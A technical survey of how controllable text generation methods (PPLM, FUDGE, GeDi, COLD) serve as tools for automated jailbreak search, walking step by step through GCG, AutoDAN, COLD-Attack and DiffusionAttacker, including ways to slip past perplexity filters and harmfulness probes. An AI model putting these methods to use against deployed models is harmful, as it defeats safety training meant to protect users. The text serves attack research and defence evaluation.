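# Controllable text generation methods as tools for adversarial prompt search

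## What controllable text generation and adversarial prompt search have in common

Controllable text generation is the area of natural language processing that studies how to make a language model write fluent text with a chosen property, such as a topic, a sentiment or a required word. Adversarial prompt search is the mostly automated search for inputs that make a model behave in a way its developers tried to prevent. Researchers in controllable generation wanted to build story-writing systems and less toxic chatbots. Those who worked on adversarial inputs came largely from security and computer vision, and they started with text classifiers before turning to chat models around 2023.

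An adversarial prompt is a text, and whoever looks for one usually wants it to have certain properties. It should look like something a person would type, and it should make another model, the target model, respond in a certain way. If we treat the effect on the target model as one more property of the text, the search becomes a problem in controllable generation. This correspondence is exact in theory but looser in practice, and we need some notation to show where.

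### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model works on tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Exponentiate them, divide by their total, and they become probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these next-token probabilities:

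p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Long texts have tiny probabilities simply because they are long, so researchers average over the tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives every token of a text probability 1/20, the text has perplexity 20, the same as if each token were picked at random from twenty equally likely options. Ordinary, predictable prose has low perplexity. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model used to compute it. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attackers typically use the target model, while defenders prefer one strong model for everything.

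Most of the algorithms also need a gradient, but text is made of discrete tokens that can't be changed by small amounts. The algorithms therefore represent the token at a given position as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the current token and 0 everywhere else. The network multiplies this vector by its table of embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens internally), and every step after that is differentiable. A single backward pass then estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how the output would change if that token took the position. These estimates are often wrong because they are linear approximations of a nonlinear function.

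### The formula for control

A pretrained language model supplies p(x). Control calls for p(x | a), the probability of a text given that it has attribute a. The joint probability of text and attribute factors in two ways, p(a) · p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x), and since p(a) is a constant once someone has picked the attribute,

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) built PPLM, the method in *Plug and Play Language Models*, on this formula. The method needs little training because p(x) comes from a large language model that doesn't have to be retrained, and p(a | x) comes from an attribute model, which can be very small. They used two kinds of attribute model. One was a hand-picked list of topic words, which needed no training, and the other was a one-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million parameters in the language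 model, GPT-2.

Suppose the desired attribute is "positive", and a language model gives "The potato is cheap" a probability of four in a million, "The potato is delightful" one in a million, and "potato delightful delightful" one in a trillion. A sentiment classifier scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.99. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.4 in a million, 0.9 in a million, and about one in a trillion. The third text has the best attribute score but ranks last because it is so improbable under the language model. Dathathri and colleagues warned that optimizing the attribute score alone will "quickly result in unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", and they added terms that keep the text close to what the unmodified model would write.

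Now let y be a target response, meaning the opening words that a search tries to make the target model produce, and let the attribute be "the target model gives y after this prompt". The formula becomes

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p_target(y | x)

*VERA-V* (2025), which deals with models that take pictures as well as text, uses this equation with the prompt split into a written part and an image. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

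log p(x | y) = log p(x) − L(x) + constant, where L(x) = −log p_target(y | x)

The attack loss L is the negative log probability of the target response given the prompt. As a harmless example, suppose the prompt asks about the weather in Lisbon and the target response is "Ahoy there". If the target model gives "Ahoy" a probability of 0.001 and then gives "there" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −log 0.0005, or about 7.6. Each reduction of the loss by 1 makes the target response about 2.7 times as likely.

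The factor p(x) can come from any language model, not only the target model. Practical methods usually weight the two factors unequally by multiplying one of the logarithms by a constant, so the result is a tuned compromise rather than a strict application of Bayes' rule. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a line of work on adversarial examples that uses a similar product, multiplying a factor for fooling the model by a factor for staying close to the original input.

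### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The baseline for everything that follows is an algorithm that leaves out p(x). Its forerunner appears in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace et al., 2019), which describes a search for short token sequences that produce a chosen prediction when added to the start of any input. The search starts with a repeated filler word and ranks replacement tokens for each position using the gradient of the loss, averaged over a batch of examples. A small beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at a time, then picks among the top candidates by their actual loss. Adding three words that made no sense together cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

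Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, brought the idea to chat models under the name Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The user's request stays untouched. After it comes a suffix of filler tokens, and the search changes only those. One round goes like this:

1. Compute the attack loss of the current prompt and its gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position.
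2. At each position, list the tokens for which the gradient predicts the largest fall in loss.
3. Build a batch of candidate suffixes. Each differs from the current one in a single token, at a random position, drawn at random from that position's list.
4. Run the target model on every candidate to get its exact attack loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

With twenty suffix positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single-token changes per round, far too many to test exactly. The search therefore uses the gradient to pick a shortlist, then evaluates those candidates exactly because the gradient can be wrong. In the Lisbon example, the gradient might rank "sailor" highly at the seventh position, and step 4 checks whether that change actually makes "Ahoy" more likely.

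Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, a 2020 method by Shin and colleagues that is nearly the same but chooses one position before trying replacements. When the task was to make a model output an exact string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, run gradient descent on continuous stand-ins for tokens, and neither produced an exact match on either model. The target models are long out of date, but the comparison still matters as evidence about optimisers because several controllable-generation methods also work on continuous stand-ins.

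The attack loss does not reward readable text. Only a tiny fraction of possible twenty-token sequences are fluent, so a search that doesn't favour them almost never ends on one. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2023) reports an average perplexity of 287,884 for GCG suffixes found on Vicuna-7B, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts.

### The perplexity filter and the missing term

The obvious defence is to exploit this gap with a perplexity filter, which flags any incoming prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) proposed such filters within weeks of GCG's release. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity among a benchmark's plain requests, without suffixes,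 so that the filter would flag none of them.

They also tried a windowed version, which checks the text in short chunks. Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens with an average negative log probability of 3, followed by 20 junk tokens averaging 11. The whole prompt averages 4.3, which gives an unremarkable perplexity of about 76, but a window that covers only the junk tokens has a perplexity near 60,000.

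The hard part is choosing the threshold, because harmless text such as code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes this problem and adds that the defence is likely to work only against prompts people cannot read. Alon and Kamfonas dealt with false alarms by training a small classifier on both perplexity and prompt length.

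The attacker's obvious response is to restore the missing term and minimise a weighted sum of attack loss and log perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this with GCG, but the optimiser could not satisfy both goals at once. Zhu and colleagues explain this convincingly. Changing one token early in a finished sentence can alter the meaning of the rest, and the number of tokens that fit varies enormously by position. Almost anything can follow "by", while very little can follow "New York Stock" except "Exchange". A method that swaps tokens at random positions handles these constraints badly.

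Researchers in controllable generation had been trading p(x) against other scores for years, and attackers now had a reason to want their algorithms. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls perplexity a "de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy".

### One extra constraint

*COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly connects the two problems. It defines an attack as a text that passes a list of yes-or-no tests, c₁(x) = 1, c₂(x) = 1 and so on up to c_m. Test c₁ is that the attack succeeds, and c₂ is that the text is fluent. The searcher chooses the others, which can require a sentiment, certain keywords or closeness in meaning to a given sentence. Without c₁, the task is ordinary controllable text generation. Guo, Yu and colleagues therefore argue that algorithms from that field can be used to find attacks once c₁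 is added, which they do by raising the probability of a target response.

Guo and colleagues' own algorithm samples in a continuous space by Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise), but their formulation is more general and lets a searcher look for more kinds of prompt. GCG can do little more than append a suffix. With a list of tests, a searcher can ask for a paraphrase of the whole request, or for a sentence that fits between two fixed ones, such as the Lisbon question and a closing "please answer cheerfully", while also making "Ahoy there" more likely. Guo and colleagues control the prompt, and they contrast this with an earlier view, which they credit to Jones and colleagues, that an attack is a way of controlling the target model's output.

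As a piece of logic the claim holds. But the one extra constraint is much harder to satisfy than the others on the list.

### Where the analogy strains

Evaluating the attribute takes more compute in adversarial prompt search than in PPLM. A PPLM attribute model uses a word list or a thousand parameters to score an attribute, such as positive sentiment, from the text alone. Computing p_target(y | x), such as the probability that the target model says "ahoy" in response to a prompt, requires running a model with billions of parameters over the whole prompt. The result also depends on things outside the text, such as the system prompt wrapped around it and the version of the target model.

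Success is also rare. If one film review in five is positive, a crude method will do: draw twenty and keep the most positive. Dathathri and colleagues used this kind of reranking as a baseline and found that it worked moderately well in some settings and poorly in others. If one fluent prompt in a billion has the desired effect, reranking is hopeless. Xu and colleagues spell out a related difficulty on the response side. Let ψ(y) score how far a response y counts as a success. The gradient of the expected score, estimated by sampling responses, is

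E[ ψ(y) · ∇ log p_target(y | x) ]

Early in a search, nearly every sampled response has ψ(y) close to zero, so the samples give almost no information about how to improve the prompt. The attack loss avoids this problem because it is computed on a target response chosen in advance. Its value changes when the target's probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, even though sampling would almost never produce the target at either probability.

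The target response is only a proxy for success. Zou and colleagues chose openings that agree to the request and restate it, reasoning that a bare "Sure" could also come from a prompt that had changed the subject. Xu and colleagues prove that when target responses are drawn from a distribution proportional to p_target(y | x) · ψ(y), the average gradient of their log likelihood equals the gradient of the log of the expected score. This distribution favours responses that are both successful and likely under the model. A single fixed opening is a crude but workable substitute for it.

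Unfinished text causes a different sort of trouble. Half a sentence about galaxies is already good evidence that the topic is astronomy. The target model, however, responds to a complete prompt, and one more clause may undo whatever the first half achieved. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the exact expression for the value of a partial text. With φ as the score of a finished text, it is

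value(start) ∝ Σ over all endings of p(ending | start) · φ(start + ending)

A partial prompt has too many possible endings to compute the sum over all of them, so some researchers train a network to approximate it. *AutoDAN* uses less computation by scoring the partial prompt as though it ended there.

### Questions for judging a method

These difficulties suggest what to ask of any algorithm that someone carries over from controllable generation.

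- Does it need gradients? If so, the searcher must have the target model's weights, or use another model and hope that the prompt transfers. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, work in a middle position they call gray-box, with access to output probabilities and no access to weights.
- Can it score unfinished text? Methods that write from left to right have to, and they inherit the problem of the endings. Methods that revise a complete draft do not.
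- Does it stay in real tokens? A search over continuous stand-ins has smooth gradients, but at the end it must convert the result into words, and the loss may jump. The size of the jump is the discretisation gap. Turbal and colleagues blame it for the trouble such methods have in forcing a specific response.
- Does it look for one best prompt or many? GCG returns a single minimum. A sampler aims at the whole distribution p(x | y), and a developer who wants to know how a model fails will learn more from fifty different prompts than from one. The training objective in *VERA-V* includes a term that rewards variety for this reason.
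- What does one evaluation cost, and how many are there? Jain and colleagues give the budget of the original GCG attack as 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models, and reckon such attacks five to six orders of magnitude more expensive than those in computer vision.

### Borrowing, resemblance and a timeline

Some borrowing between controllable text generation and adversarial prompt search is documented, and it went in both directions. Guo and colleagues built *COLD-Attack* by adding an attack loss to COLD, an existing controllable-generation algorithm. Earlier, *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) had adapted an adversarial method, the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues, to find prefixes that made GPT-2's text about different demographic groups more or less negative. It used these prefixes to even out the treatment of those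 groups.

*AutoDAN* adds an attack score to each candidate token's log probability, much as PPLM's successors add a classifier's score, but it does not cite PPLM or the best-known of those successors, FUDGE and GeDi. Zhu and colleagues do acknowledge a related watermarking scheme, which also adds a term to the logits. GCG builds on AutoPrompt and the triggers of 2019, and its paper does not mention any influence from controllable generation.

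In order of appearance:

- 2019: Wallace and colleagues publish universal triggers. Dathathri and colleagues publish PPLM.
- 2020: Sheng and colleagues turn trigger search into a control method. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) presents triggers that look natural to human readers. Lu and colleagues release NeuroLogic, a beam search that enforces keywords.
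- 2021: Yang and Klein's FUDGE uses a classifier to guide each next token.
- 2022: Qin and colleagues publish COLD. Mireshghallah and colleagues publish Mix and Match, which revises a text by repeated random edits.
- 2023: GCG appears in July, perplexity filters in August and September, *AutoDAN* in October.
- 2024: Guo and colleagues adapt COLD to attacks. Zhao and colleagues treat controlled generation and the sampling of a model's undesirable outputs as one inference problem.
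- 2025: *VERA-V* trains an attacker model to approximate p(x | y). *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) draws prompts directly from a language model that can fill in text in any order, given the desired response.
- 2026: Turbal and colleagues keep GCG's greedy selection but take the candidate tokens from a diffusion language model. Xu and colleagues connect expected success with target likelihood in October. In November *SALSA* (2026) fits a generative model to successful suffixes, so that new ones come from sampling and not from a fresh search for each request.

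## Plug-and-play attribute models: steering a model's hidden states

Before PPLM, getting a language model to write on a given topic or in a given tone usually meant training one. CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that Keskar and colleagues released in 2019, learned about fifty control codes, and adding another would have required more training. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive text, but the resulting model was useful only for that. For PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues borrowed an approach from image generation, where Plug and Play Generative Networks (2017) had joined an existing generator to a separate classifier. The generator stays unchanged, and the user can swap the attribute model, combine it with others or reduce its strength, with zero strength giving the original model's output.

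This would appeal to someone searching for adversarial prompts because fluent language models are plentiful and developers keep replacing the target models. If a target model could serve as an attribute model, a single language model could write prompts for every target.

### How PPLM writes one token

A transformer such as GPT-2 stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. Later tokens depend on the earlier text only through these stored activations, H. PPLM edits H and leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the desired topic is science.

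1. GPT-2 runs forward and produces next-token probabilities p. The attribute model computes log p(a | x). With a word list, this is the log of the total probability that p gives to the listed words.
2. A backward pass gives the gradient of that score with respect to the stored activations, and PPLM shifts them in that direction by a change ΔH:

   ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

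Here α is the step size and γ controls how strongly the gradient is normalized.
3. The same update includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new next-token distribution has moved from the original.
4. After three to ten updates, GPT-2 runs forward again with H + ΔH, which gives modified probabilities p̃.
5. PPLM samples the next token from a distribution proportional to p̃^w · p^(1−w), a weighted geometric mean of the modified and original probabilities, then repeats the process for the following token.

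The last step lowers the scores of tokens that were very unlikely under the original model. For example, suppose w = 0.9 and steering has raised two tokens to a probability of 0.1. A token with an original probability of 0.001 gets a mixed score of 0.063, while one with an original probability of one in a billion gets 0.016. *Taming the Beast* (2021), which applies PPLM to a dialogue model, includes this step "to avoid adversarial generation".

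Changing the hidden state also makes related words outside the list more likely. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. Weighted decoding can't do this because it directly raises the output probabilities of the listed words only.

When the attribute model is a trained classifier, it takes the average of GPT-2's hidden states as input. To look one token ahead, it needs the embedding of a token that PPLM hasn't sampled yet, so PPLM feeds in the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues call this a biased estimate. They also compare their greedy focus on the next token to two adversarial methods, HotFlip and the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues, so PPLM drew at least partly on work on attacks.

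### Control and fluency in the original tests

Dathathri and colleagues compared plain GPT-2 with the steered version, each with and without picking the best of several samples. Human annotators judged whether the text had the intended attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
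| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, most of the improvement came from steering. For sentiment, picking the best sample worked about as well as steering, and combining the two worked much better than either alone. Dathathri and colleagues attribute this to how often GPT-2 writes, for example, a negative sentence without steering. In direct comparisons, the best steered variant performed about as well as CTRL (56.0% against 50.0% on topic, 70.0% against 76.7% on sentiment) and much better than weighted decoding on both tasks.

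In the sentiment results, human readers rated the fluency of a single sample three quarters of a point lower after steering, while perplexity under a separate model hardly changed (42.1 before steering, 41.8 after). A perplexity filter can therefore miss a noticeable drop in fluency.

These experiments also tested PPLM as a defense against adversarial inputs. Triggers made with the code of Wallace and colleagues caused GPT-2 to produce toxic text 63.6% of the time on average. Attaching a toxicity classifier and reversing its gradient reduced the rate to 4.6%. The effect was small and mixed on three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, where rates of 10%, 12% and 8% became 6%, 4% and 10%, respectively. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that nearly the same mechanism could make a model more toxic.

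### Counterfactual sentences for testing classifiers

A counterfactual sentence is an existing sentence altered in one respect, so that a tester can check whether a classifier reacts as it should. PPLM can't produce one directly, because GPT-2 continues text and doesn't rewrite it. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2020) works around this with a system called GYC. It first looks for a change to the stored activations that makes GPT-2 reproduce the input sentence, token by token, and then steers the output from that starting point. The reconstruction is slow for long sentences.

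On Yelp reviews, a separately trained classifier gave 70% of GYC's sentences a different label from the original, compared with 36% for PPLM with a word list. Madaan and colleagues treat these label flips as test failures, which overcounts failures. If "I am very disappointed with the service" becomes "I am very pleased to get a good service", the classifier should change its label. The flip rate measures control over the text, but an adversarial example has to change the classifier's label while the correct label stays the same.

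Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, replaced GPT-2 with BART, a model pretrained to reconstruct its input. Left alone, BART returns a near copy. Their system, CASPer, perturbs BART's last hidden layer for about 100 gradient steps, minimising

−log p(a | y) + Σₜ KL(original next-token distribution ‖ modified one)

where y is the new sentence. Since the original distribution now depends on the input sentence, the second term keeps the content close as well as the language fluent. Madaan, Saha and Bedathur (2023) presented the work at an IEEE security conference as *Counterfactual Sentence Generation with Plug-and-Play Perturbation*.

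The baselines were two word-substitution methods, HotFlip, plain PPLM, and Polyjuice, a GPT-2 fine-tuned to write counterfactuals. CASPer had the lowest perplexity on both datasets, 3.44 on Yelp and 2.80 on IMDB film reviews, against 3.95 and 3.69 for HotFlip. (Values this small are probably logarithms of perplexity.) It kept less of the original meaning than the substitution methods but far more than PPLM. On Yelp, its similarity score was 0.202, against 0.365 for HotFlip and 0.064 for PPLM.

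In the robustness test, CASPer inserted place names into reviews. Madaan and colleagues assumed that a place name leaves the sentiment unchanged, so they gave the new sentences the original labels and added them to the training data of a simple sentiment classifier. Its accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.0% on Yelp and from 90.1% to 91.2% on IMDB. This gain is useful, but they did not compare it with the gain from the same amount of extra data from another source, or report how often the new sentences fooled a classifier.

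In one of their showcase examples, the goal was to turn a hostile film review positive. The result, which the sentiment classifier labelled positive, ends "It's a wonderful salute wives lenders acknowledge". Dathathri and colleagues had warned about this sort of fooling example, and the fluency term did not prevent it.

### DiffusionAttacker

*DiffusionAttacker* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest use of PPLM's idea against chat models. Its generator is DiffuSeq, a text-diffusion model that starts with random vectors in place of a sentence and removes the noise over many steps, guided by an input sentence. Wang and colleagues trained it mainly to paraphrase, so without steering it returns a reworded version of the request.

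Steering changes the vectors z at intermediate steps. The model's output layer turns z into logits, and Gumbel-Softmax converts these into approximately one-hot vectors that still let gradients through. The target model takes the resulting draft as input. The update then uses two scores.

One score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on the target model's hidden states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The loss is minus the log probability that the probe gives to "harmless". This isn't the attack loss defined earlier, since no target response is involved. The other score is one minus the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of the draft and the original request. Wang and colleagues treat the weighted sum as an attribute model p(c | z) and cite PPLM for the update:

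∇ log p(zₜ | zₜ₊₁, c) = ∇ log p(zₜ | zₜ₊₁) + ∇ log p(c | zₜ)

This is the gradient of the logarithm of both sides of the earlier control formula. The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right.

As a harmless example, suppose a probe separates weather questions from cooking questions. The search rewords "What will the weather be in Lisbon tomorrow?" until the target model's hidden state falls on the cooking side, while keeping the average embedding close to the original. It might produce "What is Lisbon's sky cooking up for tomorrow?" The probe would classify this as a cooking question, but the target model may well still answer with a forecast.

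Wang and colleagues used 900 requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and asked GPT-4o whether each response was harmful and relevant. The baselines were GCG, *COLD-Attack*, AdvPrompter (which trains a language model to write suffixes), *AutoDAN*, and a genetic algorithm also called AutoDAN. An earlier version of the paper (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the same baseline results but lower ones for DiffusionAttacker.

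| Target model | Best baseline | DiffusionAttacker, 2024 | DiffusionAttacker, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | not reported | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The published version uses a faster sampler, which helps explain why the time per prompt on Llama 3 fell from 63 seconds to 30, but not why the success rate rose. DiffusionAttacker's perplexity figures are identical in both versions to the second decimal, although a different sampler should produce different prompts. The lower success figures are safer to rely on, and they still beat every baseline. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), quotes those lower figures but swaps the Vicuna and Mistral results.

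In the published ablations on Llama 3, judged success fell from 0.87 to 0.69 without the pretrained diffusion model, and perplexity rose from 35 to 299, so the generator supplies the fluency. Replacing the probe with the log likelihood of a fixed target response lowered success to 0.71. Swapping discrete tokens, as AutoPrompt does, lowered success to 0.67 and took eight times as long.

Simple defences sharply reduced the method's success. It fell to about 0.3 on the two models tested when the defender paraphrased the prompt first, and to 0.12 and 0.13 when the target model first analysed the prompt's intent. Wang and colleagues present this as robustness, and the baselines did fare worse, at 0.17 or below. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that low perplexity is necessary but not sufficient for getting past filters, and that no paper in this line of work tested dedicated filters such as Llama Guard.

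### When the attribute is a whole target model

None of these papers runs PPLM's own update against a chat model, so we have to infer how well it would fit from the way the algorithms work.

Combining attribute models carries over well to adversarial prompt search. CASPer notes that a user can multiply the scores for "kitchen" and "electronics" by one minus the score for "electrical" to get products that match the first two but not the third. Wang and colleagues similarly added up the probe losses of three open models, hoping the prompts would also work on closed ones. They then passed the rewritten requests to existing attacks that need no access to weights. This raised the judged success rate by 2 to 14 percentage points on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which have all since been superseded.

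PPLM's need for compute is a smaller obstacle than its need for the target model's weights. Every update requires a backward pass through the target model, but a twenty-token prompt with ten updates per token needs only 200 passes. Jain and colleagues count 513,000 model evaluations for GCG. The same compute would produce hundreds of PPLM drafts, even if a backward pass takes several times as much compute as an evaluation. Masked diffusion models that infer a prompt from a desired response, which came out in late 2025, don't need the target model's weights.

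The more basic mismatch is that PPLM controls activations, but an attacker can deliver only text. When Dathathri and colleagues used PPLM to suppress toxic output, they steered the model whose behaviour they wanted to change. An attacker instead steers the model that writes the prompt. ΔH influences which words that model samples, but the target model processes those words with its activations unaltered.

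Suppose the language model writing the prompt gives "sun" and "rain" equal probability, and the attribute model receives the average of their embeddings. The target model might respond "Ahoy" to that average but not to either word on its own. This is the discretisation gap for a single token. A film review can still come out positive despite the gap, because dozens of other words would also sound positive. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* describes a related method, in which gradients from a classifier adjust the continuous input of a text generator. The search has to stay within a small ball around its starting point because it otherwise drifts into bad text.

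GYC can use scorers that accept only finished text. It samples sentences, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score well. This works when a fair share of the samples earn some reward, which is rarely the case at the start of an attack.

DiffusionAttacker avoids another weakness of PPLM, which fixes each word before generating the rest of the text. A diffusion model can revise the whole draft at every step. When Wang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a left-to-right generator steered by a learned prefix, judged success on Llama 3 dropped from 0.87 to 0.49. The prefix method differs in other ways too, so generation order may not account for the entire drop.

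Their probe is also only a proxy for attack success. It classified 87% of GCG's prompts for Llama 3 as harmless, but GPT-4o judged only 54% of GCG's attacks on that model successful. The probe may also classify a rewrite as harmless because the rewrite has in fact become harmless. The similarity score protects only weakly against this, because an average of plain token embeddings is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

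Finally, the output vectors of DiffusionAttacker's generator must line up with the target model's embedding table, so Wang and colleagues have to pretrain the generator, DiffuSeq, with the target's vocabulary. A target model with a different tokenizer needs a new generator, and plug-and-play methods set out to avoid this kind of training.

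## Discriminator-guided decoding: scoring each next token

PPLM changes a language model's activations, which takes several backward passes for each token generated. A less compute-intensive family of methods adjusts only the model's next-token probabilities. At each position, the language model produces candidate tokens, a discriminator (a model that predicts whether a text has the attribute) scores them, and the method picks one using both the language model's probabilities and the discriminator's scores.

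An advantage of writing adversarial prompts from left to right is that the method never has to change an early word and so disrupt the later ones. At every position, it has an exact list of the tokens that would read naturally. This also narrows the search to positions with real alternatives, since there is nothing to choose where grammar allows only one sensible token.

### FUDGE: predicting how the text will turn out

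Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply the control formula to one token at a time:

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · p(a | x₁…xₜ)

The language model supplies the first factor, and a small classifier supplies the second. The attribute a describes the finished text, but the classifier gets only the beginning. Yang and Klein therefore train it on every prefix of each training text, giving each prefix the label of the whole text. If a formal email begins "I would be", then "I", "I would" and "I would be" all count as formal examples. The classifier learns how often texts with a given beginning end up formal, which is why the name stands for "future discriminators".

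In one of FUDGE's poetry examples, a line has to reach ten syllables and rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would rhyme but come too early. FUDGE generates "pretty" first, which makes "clear" the tenth syllable. A method that scores only the text so far has no basis for preferring "pretty" here.

If the forecasts were exact, the procedure would sample exactly from p(x | a). Write V(x₁…xₜ) for p(a | x₁…xₜ). Averaging V over all next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives V for the text before that token. Each step therefore multiplies the probability of the text by V(x₁…xₜ) / V(x₁…xₜ₋₁), and the intermediate values cancel, leaving p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a). Real classifiers only approximate V, and FUDGE also considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each position to save time.

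FUDGE needs only the output probabilities from the language model. Yang and Klein used it to generate 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. In paired comparisons, human judges found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent. Plain weighted decoding, which adds a fixed bonus to each word on a topic list, often just repeated the list.

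The poetry experiment is more relevant to adversarial search because success is rare. Given the first line of a couplet from one of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the system had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT-2 and PPLM never succeeded, a fine-tuned GPT-2 succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE 44%. FUDGE's training data, ten million samples from GPT-2, contained essentially no correct couplets. But correct metre, rhymes and sentence endings each occur often enough to learn from, so Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each and added the predictors' log probabilities.

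Someone who wants a target model to say "Ahoy there" also starts with almost no successful examples, but has no obvious way to split that attribute into more common parts. They could instead train a predictor on the attack loss, which varies even among failed prompts. They would then have to run the target model to label each training example, and collect new labels for each new target model.

### GeDi: scoring the whole vocabulary at once

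An ordinary classifier has to process each candidate token separately, so a vocabulary of tens of thousands requires tens of thousands of forward passes per position. FUDGE reduces the computation by using a small classifier on a short list of candidates. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) scores the whole vocabulary in two passes.

They use a class-conditional language model, which has learned to write differently depending on a label at the start of the text. Run it once with the label "positive" and once with "negative", and Bayes' rule turns the results into a classification:

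p(a | x₁…xₜ) = p(a) · p(x₁…xₜ | a) / [ p(a) · p(x₁…xₜ | a) + p(ā) · p(x₁…xₜ | ā) ]

Here ā is the opposite label. Suppose the text so far is equally likely under both labels, and the next token "delightful" has probability 0.03 under "positive" and 0.01 under "negative". If it is chosen, the probability that the text is positive becomes 0.75. A token with equal probabilities under the two labels scores 0.5, however common it is. Comparing the labels this way removes much of the influence of the training data's style and subject matter. For example, a model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under either label, so the word gets no advantage.

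GeDi then multiplies the main model's probability by this score raised to a power above 1, which strengthens the control but departs from Bayes' rule. With GPT-2 XL as the main model, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model and 3.116 for PPLM. It also gave stronger control than PPLM. When the aim was negative text, human raters scored GeDi's tone 1.98 and PPLM's 2.62 on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive).

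This shortcut doesn't carry over directly to a search against a chat model. GeDi's scorer models texts given their class, so the equivalent here would be a model of prompts given that they succeed. The target model instead predicts responses from prompts, so scoring each candidate exactly requires a separate evaluation of the target.

### AutoDAN: choosing an adversarial token

The *AutoDAN* of Zhu and colleagues keeps that cost down by using a gradient to make a shortlist, as GCG does. The target model supplies both the probability of the text and the attack score. Take the Lisbon weather question again, with "Ahoy there" as the target response, and suppose the search has already added "Answer like a". The next token comes from these steps:

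1. Put a random token in the new position. One forward and one backward pass give the log probability of every possible token there, and a gradient estimate of how much each would raise the log probability of "Ahoy there".
2. Add the two numbers for each token, with a weight on the gradient, and keep the highest-scoring tokens. The current token stays on the list too.
3. Evaluate the target model on every token v in the shortlist and compute

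   score(v) = log p(v | text so far) − w · L(text so far + v)

   where L is the attack loss and w its weight.
4. Sample a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Return to step 1 with this token in place of the random one, until the same token comes out on top for a second time.
5. Append the chosen token and move to the next position.

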